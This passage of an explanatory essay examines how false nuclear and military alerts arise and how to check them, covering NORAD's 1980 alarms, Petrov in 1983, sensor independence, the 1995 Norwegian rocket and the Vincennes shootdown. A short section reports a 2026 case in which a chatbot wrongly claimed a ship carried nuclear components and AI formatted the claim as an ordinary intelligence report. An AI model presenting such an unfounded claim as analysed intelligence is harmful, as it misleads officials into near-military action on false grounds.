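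| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | NORAD gave its formal assessment that there was no attack |
| 32 | The conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

All the false numbers reached SAC and the Pentagon over the circuit from NORAD. SAC could check the reported submarine-launched missiles itself against direct sensor data, which showed no launches. The satellites should also have detected the 2,020 reported ICBMs, but SAC had to ask NORAD for the radar tracks.

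NORAD's staff never saw the false missiles, because their screen received its data by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment. Each side was describing its own screen correctly to the other. In a later memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that this had caused a delay, because the people best able to analyse the false data could not see them.

Comparing displays exposed the fault quickly. SAC and the Pentagon had different numbers at different times, and Fort Ritchie had none. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater write that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

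Even so, the alarm took 33 minutes to end, slightly longer than the flight of an ICBM. According to the senators, the duty officer convened the second conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered protective steps. The president's airborne command post had already taxied out at the start of the alarm, but an officer had kept it on the ground. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the data false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

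*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds the senators' explanation far too generous and asks why nobody ended the alarm at NORAD's first all-clear. It suggests that the checklist lacked an option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". This seems right. If a procedure covers only an attack or no attack, officers who find that a display is broken have no approved way to report it, so they continue with the steps for an attack.

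After 3 June the command posts kept a secure telephone line open between them, so that a person at one could immediately warn that a display at another was false. Brzezinski (1980) circulated a fact sheet that calls this arrangement "Voice Tell". NORAD's engineers also installed software to catch the error, then ran the computers in the same configuration as before, hoping to make it recur.

The false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again. This time the Pentagon convened a conference after two minutes, NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended two minutes later. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. No threat assessment conference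 took place, and the president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The open line probably helped, as did the memory of the previous Tuesday's false warning.

### What went wrong inside the message

After the alarm of 3 June, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had put the information on the display. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, answered that they were connected, though the connection apparently had not caused both to malfunction, and that nobody yet knew what had produced the information. Carter's first question is worth asking whenever two screens agree, because connected systems can share an error.

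The cause was almost certainly an integrated circuit that was replacing zeros with 2s. In the usual four-bit code for decimal digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the six of 6 June. Turning a 0 into a 9 (1001) or a 6 (0110) would take two wrong bits. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins. NORAD could not make the circuit fail again, and in August Brown wrote that the physical cause was still unknown. He also warned that the system contained 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, built to commercial rather than military quality.

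Besides the chip, Brown blamed programs that could not detect such errors and the lack of any way for NORAD's staff to see what they were sending. He thought fixing any one of the three beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarms.

The simplest error check is a parity bit, which the sender adds to a group of bits so that the number of ones is always even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the receiver detects the error, but if two flip, it stays even and the error goes unnoticed. NORAD's system had a worse weakness because its computers removed the checks from a message and added new ones as they passed it along. A check calculated after an error occurs matches the corrupted message, so it can't reveal the error.

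NORAD therefore added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the bits of a message as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x), each 0 or 1. It multiplies M(x) by xʳ, divides the result by an agreed polynomial G(x) of degree r, and attaches the remainder R(x) to the message. What it transmits is

T(x) = xʳM(x) + R(x)

which G(x) divides exactly, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver divides by G(x) again, and any remainder means that the message has changed. With a suitable G(x), this catches every burst of errors up to r bits long. About one in 2ʳ longer bursts gets through, or one in 65,536 if r is 16. Brown accepted a further three months without the main computer to have the check installed.

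The check must be added before the message reaches the component that fails, and it shows only that the message arrived as it was sent. It would not have helped in November 1979 if the simulated attack data passed between computers without error.

NORAD also got alarms that sounded whenever a warning went out to SAC or the Pentagon, and a display of its outgoing messages. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC's new rule was that it would not ready its forces until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence or the sensors sent SAC warning data directly.

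Another, simpler change gave NORAD's test message its own format, with no field for the number of missiles. The test message had previously used the same format as a real attack report, so one wrong digit could make a line test look like an attack.

### The night call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story about these alarms, one almost reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski was Carter's national security adviser, and William Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him of some 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

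The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979. Gates's explanation, that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits that day's alarm. Kimball's essay, revised in 2020 after the Archive published more documents, dates the call to 3 June 1980 but still gives the 1979 simulation as its cause.

The documents fit June 1980 better, though not decisively. That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom was on the conference call and wrote the next day that he had found it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020, which is closer to 250 and 2,200 than the 1979 figure of 1,400 is. Brown described the 1979 alarm as "completely contained within the command and control community", which would be odd if the national security adviser had been about to wake the president. Sources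 also told The New York Times at the time that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive considered this misleading because it believed that Brzezinski had been called. If that call came in June 1980, the newspaper may have been right.

The June 1980 date also presents a problem, because the threat assessment conference began nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Anyone who joined then should not have heard that an all-out attack was under way. Odom may have been on the line earlier, or the story may have been exaggerated in retelling.

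The story of Odom waking Brzezinski may also include details of a third alarm. In the memorandum *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called him at four that morning, 3 October, about a single missile apparently falling towards the sea off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Since he told Brzezinski about the call in a memorandum, he probably did not wake him that night.

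Brown's reports on the 1979 and 1980 alarms do not mention a call to Brzezinski or anyone coming within a minute of telephoning the president. This part of the story depends on what Brzezinski told Gates.

### The Chinese ship of 2026

A false claim can also enter a warning system as text. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that, in the spring, a chatbot had misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. AI then formatted the claim as a normal intelligence report. Preparations to board the ship were under way when officials examined the basis for the claim.

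CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, so its details may change. Unlike the NORAD alarms, this case involved interpreted intelligence and no sensor alarm, so there was no radar crew to telephone. To check such a report, an official has to ask for the cargo manifest, photograph or intercepted message behind it. If the only source is the chatbot's answer, nobody has yet produced any evidence about the cargo.

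With the ship, as with the NORAD alarms, a standard format hid where the claim came from. In 1979, NORAD's displays showed simulated missiles just as they would have shown real ones. In 1980, a line test looked like an attack report because it used the same format. An official who receives a normal intelligence report will assume that an analyst drew it from collected material. Standard formats save time because readers don't have to ask where each item came from, which also makes these formats dangerous when something unusual gets into one.

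Errors are harder to notice in the ship case than they were in June 1980, when the data soon looked false because missiles appeared and disappeared and 220 warheads had supposedly landed without exploding. Language models write fluently and tend to make plausible mistakes, so a reader is much less likely to notice from the text alone that something is wrong. Verification then depends mostly on the fifth step of the procedure, finding out who or what wrote the conclusion.

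### What a traceable alert should carry

Command posts can't give up standard formats, since officers with minutes to decide have no time for free prose. But the format can have fields for the alert's origin, which someone can check without an investigation:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The sensor, and a link to its raw record | The checker can see the echo, frame, recording or log entry itself |
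| A direct contact at the sensor, on a separate line | The checker can bypass the computer that gave the alert |
| The state of the sensor and the connection | "Nothing detected" means little if the sensor is switched off |
| Live, test, exercise or line check | Nobody has to guess this from the content |
| Times of observation, processing and sending, in one stated time zone | Old or replayed data stand out |
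| Each program or person that changed the data | The checker knows where an error could have entered |
| The author of the conclusion, and what it was based on | A chatbot's guess does not pass for an analyst's finding |
| An error-detecting code added at the sensor and kept to the end | The display can reject a message that changed on the way |

The reported times of the alarms conflict. Budura puts the start of the 3 June alarm at 05:25 and the 6 June alarm at 19:49, while Hart and Goldwater give 2:26 a.m. and 3:38 p.m. Eastern time. The times differ by about three hours on the first date and more than four on the second, so no single time-zone difference explains both gaps. This is a minor problem for historians, but it would be a serious one for a duty officer trying to decide whether two messages describe the same launch.

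The test label should be part of the data from creation, and every program that handles the data should have to pass the label on. If operators have to add it by hand, one will eventually forget. An AI tool that sorts or summarizes alerts should also add its name to the list of authors and keep the original attached, because nobody can trace an alert back past a summary that has replaced the original.

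An alert may arrive with some of these fields empty. The checker should then pass it on as "origin not established" and keep looking. The officers of June 1980 had no approved way to pass on an alert with that label. The checker shouldn't treat the alert as false because fields are missing, since a real attack would probably damage communications lines.

An alert can also pass all of these checks and still be false. Tracing the Thule alert to its source would have shown that the radar was working and the echo was real, but someone would still have had to recognize that the echo came from the Moon.

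## Comparing the alert with other sensors and with a plausible attack

When the sensor is working and its signal is real, as at Thule, the checker needs evidence from outside the system, such as another sensor's report or knowledge of how an enemy would probably attack. Under a US missile warning rule called dual phenomenology, two sensors that use different physical principles should report an attack before officers treat it as confirmed.

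### What satellites and radars can each detect

An infrared satellite detects the plume of hot gas behind a missile while its motor burns. A radar detects echoes from the missile or its warheads once they rise above the horizon. The two sensors can give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can look like a plume to a satellite, but it produces no missile-like radar echo. The Moon and orbiting debris return radar echoes but have no plume.

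Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how satellite designers reduce the problem of sunlight. Burning rocket fuel produces water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb most sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark. But this absorption also hides the plume from a satellite looking towards the edge of the Earth until the missile has climbed 10–15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30–40 km at the longer one, which takes roughly the first minute of flight.

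Radars have to wait much longer because of the curvature of the Earth. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, estimates how much warning each sensor gives of an intercontinental missile. Subtracting his figures from a flight of about 30 minutes gives the approximate time of the first report:

| Sensor | Warning before impact | First report after launch |
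|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | About 30 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| Radar close to the attacker, such as Thule | Up to 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Radar on home territory | About 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

Waiting for a second sensor can therefore use up more than half of the available time. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes two policies on whether to wait. Under "launch on warning", reports from either satellites or radars are enough for leaders to consider firing back. Under "launch under attack", both must report, which screens out more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. If a submarine fires from close to the coast, there may be effectively no time left after the second report.

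### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had fewer radars than it wanted and relied heavily on its new Oko ("eye") warning satellites. Nine of them were meant to take turns monitoring the US missile fields from long, elliptical orbits. Near the top of its orbit, a satellite viewed those fields at the edge of the Earth's disc, so a climbing missile would stand out against black space.

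For this to work, the satellite has to be low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig gives the highest permissible angle, α, at the moment when the missile's motor burns out:

cos α = (R + c) / (R + b)

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,378 km), c is the height of the cloud tops and b is the height of the missile. With clouds at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, α is about 14 degrees. If the satellite is any higher than that, it sees the missile against clouds, which may be sunlit. (Podvig puts the top of the orbit at 39,700 km, while Forden and his co-authors give 32,000. Both say the satellites took 12 hours to go round, which fits only the higher figure.)

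Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellites' control station, Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow. He described the alarm thirty years later in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". The missiles appeared to have come from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

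Podvig (2002) writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues suggest that the Sun, the missile field and the satellite Cosmos 1382 lined up near the autumn equinox, and that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight toward the satellite, with less air above them to absorb the light than lower clouds would have had. Later accounts often present this explanation as established, but Forden and colleagues called it a guess.

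The exact alignment proposed in this guess is hard to reconcile with the time of the alert. Midnight in Moscow is early afternoon in Montana, where the Sun in late September is then about 40 degrees above the horizon. That is too high for a level sheet of cloud to mirror sunlight towards a satellite less than 15 degrees up. Sunlight may have reached the sensor without such an exact alignment, so the timing casts more doubt on the alignment than on sunlight as the cause.

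Forden and his co-authors also point out that from 1984 the Soviet Union kept a satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a second angle on the missile fields. Reflections would be very unlikely to fool both satellites at once. But the Soviet leadership had approved a high-orbit system of this kind in 1973, according to Podvig, so its arrival is weak evidence of what went wrong in 1983.

### What the observers and the radars could tell Petrov

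Petrov told the BBC that another group of specialists had registered no missiles. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but they were probably the people who watched images from the satellites. Podvig writes that each satellite had a main infrared telescope and several smaller ones that probably gave operators a wide view in infrared and visible light. These observers used different instruments and checked the images by eye, so a fault in the detection software would not have affected them. But they were looking from the same satellite in the same direction. It is also unclear how often they could have seen a real plume, and therefore how strong their report was as evidence against a launch.

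Petrov said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use this information and in others that it helped him decide, according to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020).

The ground radars could not have helped Petrov when he called his command, because they would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles were real. Russia Matters reports his recollection that the radars showed no sign of an attack, which was surely true. But he told TASS that he called two minutes after the alarm. Even on Forden and colleagues' more generous estimate of 15 minutes' warning, radars on Soviet territory would have needed at least another 13 minutes to detect a missile from Montana. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) also notes that radar would have detected the missiles only minutes later.

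He then waited. He said that after 23 minutes he realized nothing had happened. By then the radars should have been tracking warheads for several minutes, so the lack of detections had become good evidence of a false alarm.

### What he reported, and whether it prevented a war

There is good evidence that the alarm happened. Yuri Votintsev, a former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it in the 1990s, and a semi-official Russian history also mentions it, though it gives the month as July. The details of what happened in the control room come mostly from accounts Petrov gave many years later.

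Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors and told them it was false. The BBC article quotes his account of telephoning the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. However, the article's narration repeats the popular version, in which he kept the alarm from his superiors, and Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert on. His superiors probably knew about the alarm before he called, because the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically.

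The BBC also states that retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig disagrees, and told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button." He gives his reasons in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), on his website, Russian strategic nuclear forces. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the alarm as false. Even if none had, he argues, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate. They would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

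This seems the better account, but it is open to doubt. Podvig himself wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union became able to launch on warning in 1982, when it connected the satellites to its command system. He later came to think that Soviet geography made a launch-on-warning policy more or less impossible. He also admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

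PIR Center goes much further and calls the night "an ordinary routine moment". It relies on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the control system. Podvig writes that they were on combat duty from 1982. He also cites a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer after the alarm, which suggests that the minister did not see it as routine. The claim that Petrov's report alone prevented a nuclear war has little support, but he did give his superiors a correct assessment while the computer was sending them a false one.

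### Did five missiles make sense?

Petrov's best-known reason was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His training had taught him to expect a massive strike. (He gave other reasons as well. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks suspiciously easily, he distrusted the new satellites, and, as Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes him, "I had a funny feeling in my gut".)

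A likelihood ratio can express the argument about numbers. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would show five missiles or fewer in its opening minutes, while half of all false alarms would. The ratio is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so a count that low divides the odds of an attack by 50. In the missile-warning example, the chance of attack falls from 0.1 per cent, based on the alert alone, to 0.002 per cent. In the crisis version, it falls from 8.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

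These inputs are invented, and the "one in 100" depends on how the enemy would attack. An enemy might open with a few missiles to kill the leadership or disable the warning system. Forden and his co-authors describe how a handful of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars and hide the main attack. This is one reason a single research rocket from Norway alarmed Russia in 1995. If one attack in five began with such a small salvo, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4, and the crisis probability would fall only to 3.7 per cent. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks would also have a reason to start with one.

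The objection is weaker for the attack shown on Petrov's screen. Missiles from Montana would take half an hour to arrive and spend much of that time in view of Soviet sensors. Submarines could have struck in half the time, so five land-based missiles were an odd choice for an opening strike. Two minutes after the alarm, Petrov could say only that there had been five missiles so far, but his argument grew stronger every minute that no sixth appeared.

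He was less confident than the example suggests, and told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. To arrive at those odds after giving the count of five a ratio of 0.02, he must have thought an attack 98 per cent likely before he considered the count. More probably, he never weighed the evidence this way, or the siren and the word "highest" had made the base rate very hard to keep in mind.

Forden asks what would have happened if the sunlight had caused hundreds of false launch detections instead of five. Petrov's argument would then have suggested a real attack, as it would have during the simulated raid at NORAD in 1979. An implausible attack pattern is therefore better evidence of a false alarm than a plausible one is of a real attack.

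### What a second sensor adds to the probability

In the missile-warning example, the system gives on average 0.95 true alerts and 1,000 false ones in 1,000 years. If a second sensor confirms 95 per cent of the attacks and 0.1 per cent of the false alarms, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001, or 950.

Over those 1,000 years, the second sensor confirms about 0.9 true alerts and one false alert. An alert that was almost certainly false before confirmation therefore has a probability of 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, of being true once confirmed.

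This calculation assumes that the sensors make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of false alarms come from a common-cause failure, a single fault or event that makes both sensors wrong at once. The second sensor will then confirm all of those false alarms and 0.1 per cent of the rest, for a total of 1.099 per cent. Over 1,000 years that is 11 confirmed false alarms instead of one, and the probability that a confirmed alert is true drops to about 8 per cent.

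| | Alert alone | Confirmed by an independent sensor | Confirmed, with 1% common-cause failure | Second sensor silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times (one attack in 1,000 years) | 0.1% | 47% | 8% | 0.005% |
| Severe crisis (one attack in 10 years) | 8.7% | 99% | 89% | 0.5% |

A better second sensor can't solve this problem, because even one with no errors of its own would confirm the 1 per cent of false alarms whose cause affects both sensors. Its likelihood ratio therefore could not exceed 100, and in ordinary times a confirmed alert would still have less than a 9 per cent chance of being true.

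Adding a third sensor as good as the second helps only if the fault shared by the first two does not affect it. If it is free of that fault and also reports an attack, the probability of an attack rises from 8 per cent to about 99 per cent. If the same fault affects all three, the probability stays at about 8 per cent, although an officer would see three sensors in agreement.

Officers may also mistake strategic intelligence for a second source that confirms an alert. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' article quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. But intelligence that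 an attack has become more likely belongs in the base rate. In the example, it raises the probability of an attack after a single alert to 8.7 per cent, far short of high confidence.

### When silence is evidence

If the second sensor is working, has a clear view and has had time to detect the missiles, its silence is strong evidence against an attack. It would stay silent in 5 per cent of attacks and 99.9 per cent of false alarms, a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which divides the odds of an attack by 20. In a severe crisis, the probability of an attack falls from 8.7 to 0.5 per cent. The possibility of common-cause failure makes almost no difference here, because a fault that caused false alarms in both sensors would have made the second one report an attack.

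Until a sensor could have detected an attack, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence for or against one. The Soviet radars could not yet have detected an attack when Petrov telephoned. A procedure that only requires checking whether radar confirms the alert may lead the officer to answer "no" two minutes after launch, when it is too early for radar to detect the missiles. The procedure should state when each sensor would be expected to report a real attack, and the officer should not count silence before that time as evidence of a false alarm.

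The same is true of a sensor that can't see the place in question. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System* (2002), Russia's satellites in elliptical orbits had two blind periods a day in early 1999, one lasting nearly six hours and the other about an hour. The problem may have returned, since headlines in the *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December that they were "not in good shape".

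A second sensor's silence is weaker evidence against an attack if the sensor might not cover the missile's route. If it has an even chance of covering the route, it will be silent in 52.5 per cent of attacks, counting both those outside its view and those it misses. Its silence then roughly halves the odds of an attack, whereas silence from a sensor with full coverage would divide them by 20.

Barrett and his co-authors cite Blair's finding that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared in a crisis to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. An outage is evidence of an attack if attacks cause outages more often than ordinary faults do. But equipment also breaks down in a crisis, perhaps more often than usual because crews are working it harder. If outages count as confirmation, a false alarm from one sensor and a blown fuse in another could look like two reports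 of an attack.

### How to test whether two sources are independent

Two sources are independent, for this purpose, if a false report from one makes a false report from the other no more likely. Having two names, two screens or two manufacturers doesn't guarantee this. The checker, or preferably the designer long before any alert, should go through what the sources might share:

| Shared element | What to ask | How both can go wrong |
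|---|---|---|
| Data | Do both reports start from the same raw record? | One false message appears on several command posts' displays |
| Software | Does the same program process both signals? | One bug creates two false tracks |
| Power and communications | Would one failure affect both? | A power surge corrupts both readings |
| Training data | Did both classifiers learn from the same examples? | Both take the same kind of phone for a gun |
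| Location | Do both look from the same place, in the same direction? | Sunlight dazzles two sensors on one satellite |
| Analysts | Did the second person know what the first had concluded? | The second sees what the first described |
| Assumptions | Would both expect an attack for the same reason? | Fear of war colours both readings |

Assumptions are the hardest to inspect because they don't appear in a wiring diagram. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a programme called RYAN to collect signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* concludes that the KGB abandoned caution and proper tradecraft in collecting this material, and relied heavily on East German intelligence. An officer who had both a satellite alarm and these reports would have seemed to have two separate sources. But if leaders have told their collectors to look for signs of an attack, the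 reports partly reflect the leaders' fears.

Few pairs of sources are independent in every respect, but a partly independent pair can still be useful. The observers at Serpukhov-15 relied on the same satellite as the computer but not on its detection program, so they could have exposed a software error, though perhaps not a false signal caused by sunlight. So it helps to ask which explanation of the alert the second source could rule out. If the checker suspects sunlight, a radar or a satellite at another angle is more useful than another instrument on the same spacecraft.

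The same reasoning applies to smaller systems. A microphone and a camera make a good pair for detecting a shooting because different things cause their false alarms. A firework may set off the microphone, and a phone that looks like a gun may set off the camera. But if the camera detects a gun before anyone has fired, the microphone's silence isn't evidence of a false alarm. If two network intrusion detectors use the same supplier's list of dangerous addresses, an error in that list can affect both, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

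Records of past alarms can reveal dependence. If the sensors in the missile-warning example were independent, both should give a false alarm at the same time about once in 1,000 years. Two such coincidences in ten years would be almost conclusive evidence of a shared cause. Showing that no shared cause exists is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that common-cause failures make up less than 1 per cent of false alarms, operators would need about 300 false alarms in a row with no common-cause failure among them, which would take three centuries at one false alarm a year. They can learn faster by causing faults deliberately, such as by cutting power to one sensor or feeding false data into one channel, and watching whether the other changes too, although this will find only the shared faults that somebody thought to test.

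## Deciding whether a real object is hostile

A second sensor will usually detect a real object whether or not the object is hostile. In the missile-warning example, the second sensor's confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 950. But when a research rocket or an airliner causes the false alarm, the second sensor will confirm it about as often as it would a real attack. The ratio is then about 1, so the confirmation barely changes the odds of an attack. More sensors won't help, so the checker has to find out what the object is and what it is doing.

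### The evidence, and how it fails

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an automatic exchange of radio signals. A ship or battery sends a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft answers. Modes 1 and 2 are for military use, Mode 3 is used by both civil and military aircraft, and Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would need the key to send it, but a Mode 3 reply is weak evidence because any aircraft can send one.

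Silence is harder to interpret. An enemy will not give a valid reply, but neither will a friend whose transponder is broken or has the wrong codes. Suppose 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and enemies never answer. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20. If the odds of an attacker were 1 to 20 beforehand, they are now even. But if the ship's own IFF equipment has failed, no aircraft can answer, the ratio is 1, and the chance of an attacker is still about 5 per cent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault can't tell the two cases apart.

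Speed and altitude often fit both a hostile aircraft and a harmless one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives 350–400 knots as the speed of Iranian F-14 fighters on patrol. The airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down was flying at about 380 knots. The investigators considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is harmless. They thought a ship would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but an airliner that has just taken off is still below that altitude.

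A course towards the observer is weaker evidence than it seems, because ships sail under air routes and naval aircraft fly home to their carriers. Origin is useful only if the airfield or launch site has one kind of user. A notified flight can be hard to recognize because flights leave late and notices get lost, and an attacker can also fly along a published route. A radio reply that fits the radar track is good evidence, but a missing reply may only mean that the pilot was listening to another frequency or didn't realize the call was for him.

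### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian-American team launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had notified embassies in Oslo on 21 December. The notice described a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket and gave the areas where its stages would fall. It allowed for a launch on any morning between 15 January and 10 February, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions.

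The notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The Nuclear Museum blames a bureaucratic error that kept the message from Russian officials altogether. Someone in Moscow may instead have registered the letter and seen nothing unusual in it. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by then, though none as big as this one. Even a crew that had the notice could not have matched a particular radar track to it with much confidence, because it gave only a four-week launch window.

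The radar at Olenegorsk, in north-west Russia, detected what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance resembled those of the Trident II, a US submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket was real, but nobody could yet calculate where it would land, because a rocket's path keeps changing while its motors burn. After the last motor stops, a computer can predict the impact point from the rocket's position and velocity.

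The notice put the last stage's impact about 1,800 km away, almost due north of the launch site. An officer at the warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket had been heading towards Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and that no extraordinary action was necessary. In most of the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the crews resolved the alarm quickly, and in several accounts they did so within minutes. In one, the whole crisis lasted about half an hour.

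They disagree about how dangerous it was. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. He relied on the claim that President Boris Yeltsin had opened his "nuclear briefcase", which connected him to his commanders. Yeltsin said publicly that he had used it for the first time. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene the next day. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. (In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, however, he writes that the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command.)

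Several people had reasons to exaggerate. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his briefcase. The warning forces were also trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces. These motives don't prove that the briefcase stayed shut, but Podvig's strongest argument doesn't depend on whether it did. He says that Russia's system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes that the alert did reach the briefcase but writes that it reportedly never reached the missile crews. These points make Pry's ranking look hard to defend.

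### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, recorded the aircraft's movements and many of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation could therefore compare the crew's memories with data from the same moments. Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

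| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft detected 47 miles away at 900 feet; Mode 3 reply, code 6760 | Several people thought the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14; its staff denied this |
| 06:48 | 44 miles away, climbing | An operator looked at the airline schedule and found no matching flight |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles away, climbing | First radio warning; no answer |
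| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; Mode 3 only | The identification supervisor reported a Mode 2 reply and a possible F-14; another operator labelled the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-defence officer told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; another officer told the captain it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet, climbing | The captain held fire at 20 miles; some operators later remembered a descent starting about here |
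| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | An operator called out ranges and altitudes in every gap on the voice circuit; two people later remembered 7,700 or 7,800 feet |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | The air-defence officer told the captain that the aircraft was descending and speeding up; the captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05 |

The missiles left the ship 17 seconds after that and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

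The F-14 label probably came from a different aircraft. Selecting a track on the screen did not move the IFF set's range window. The operator had to move it by hand, and the set interrogated whatever was inside it. The supervisor left the window near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew out of it. Radio signals were traveling unusually far in that day's weather, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Another operator then interrogated the airliner again and got only a Mode 3 reply, but the track kept its F-14 label.

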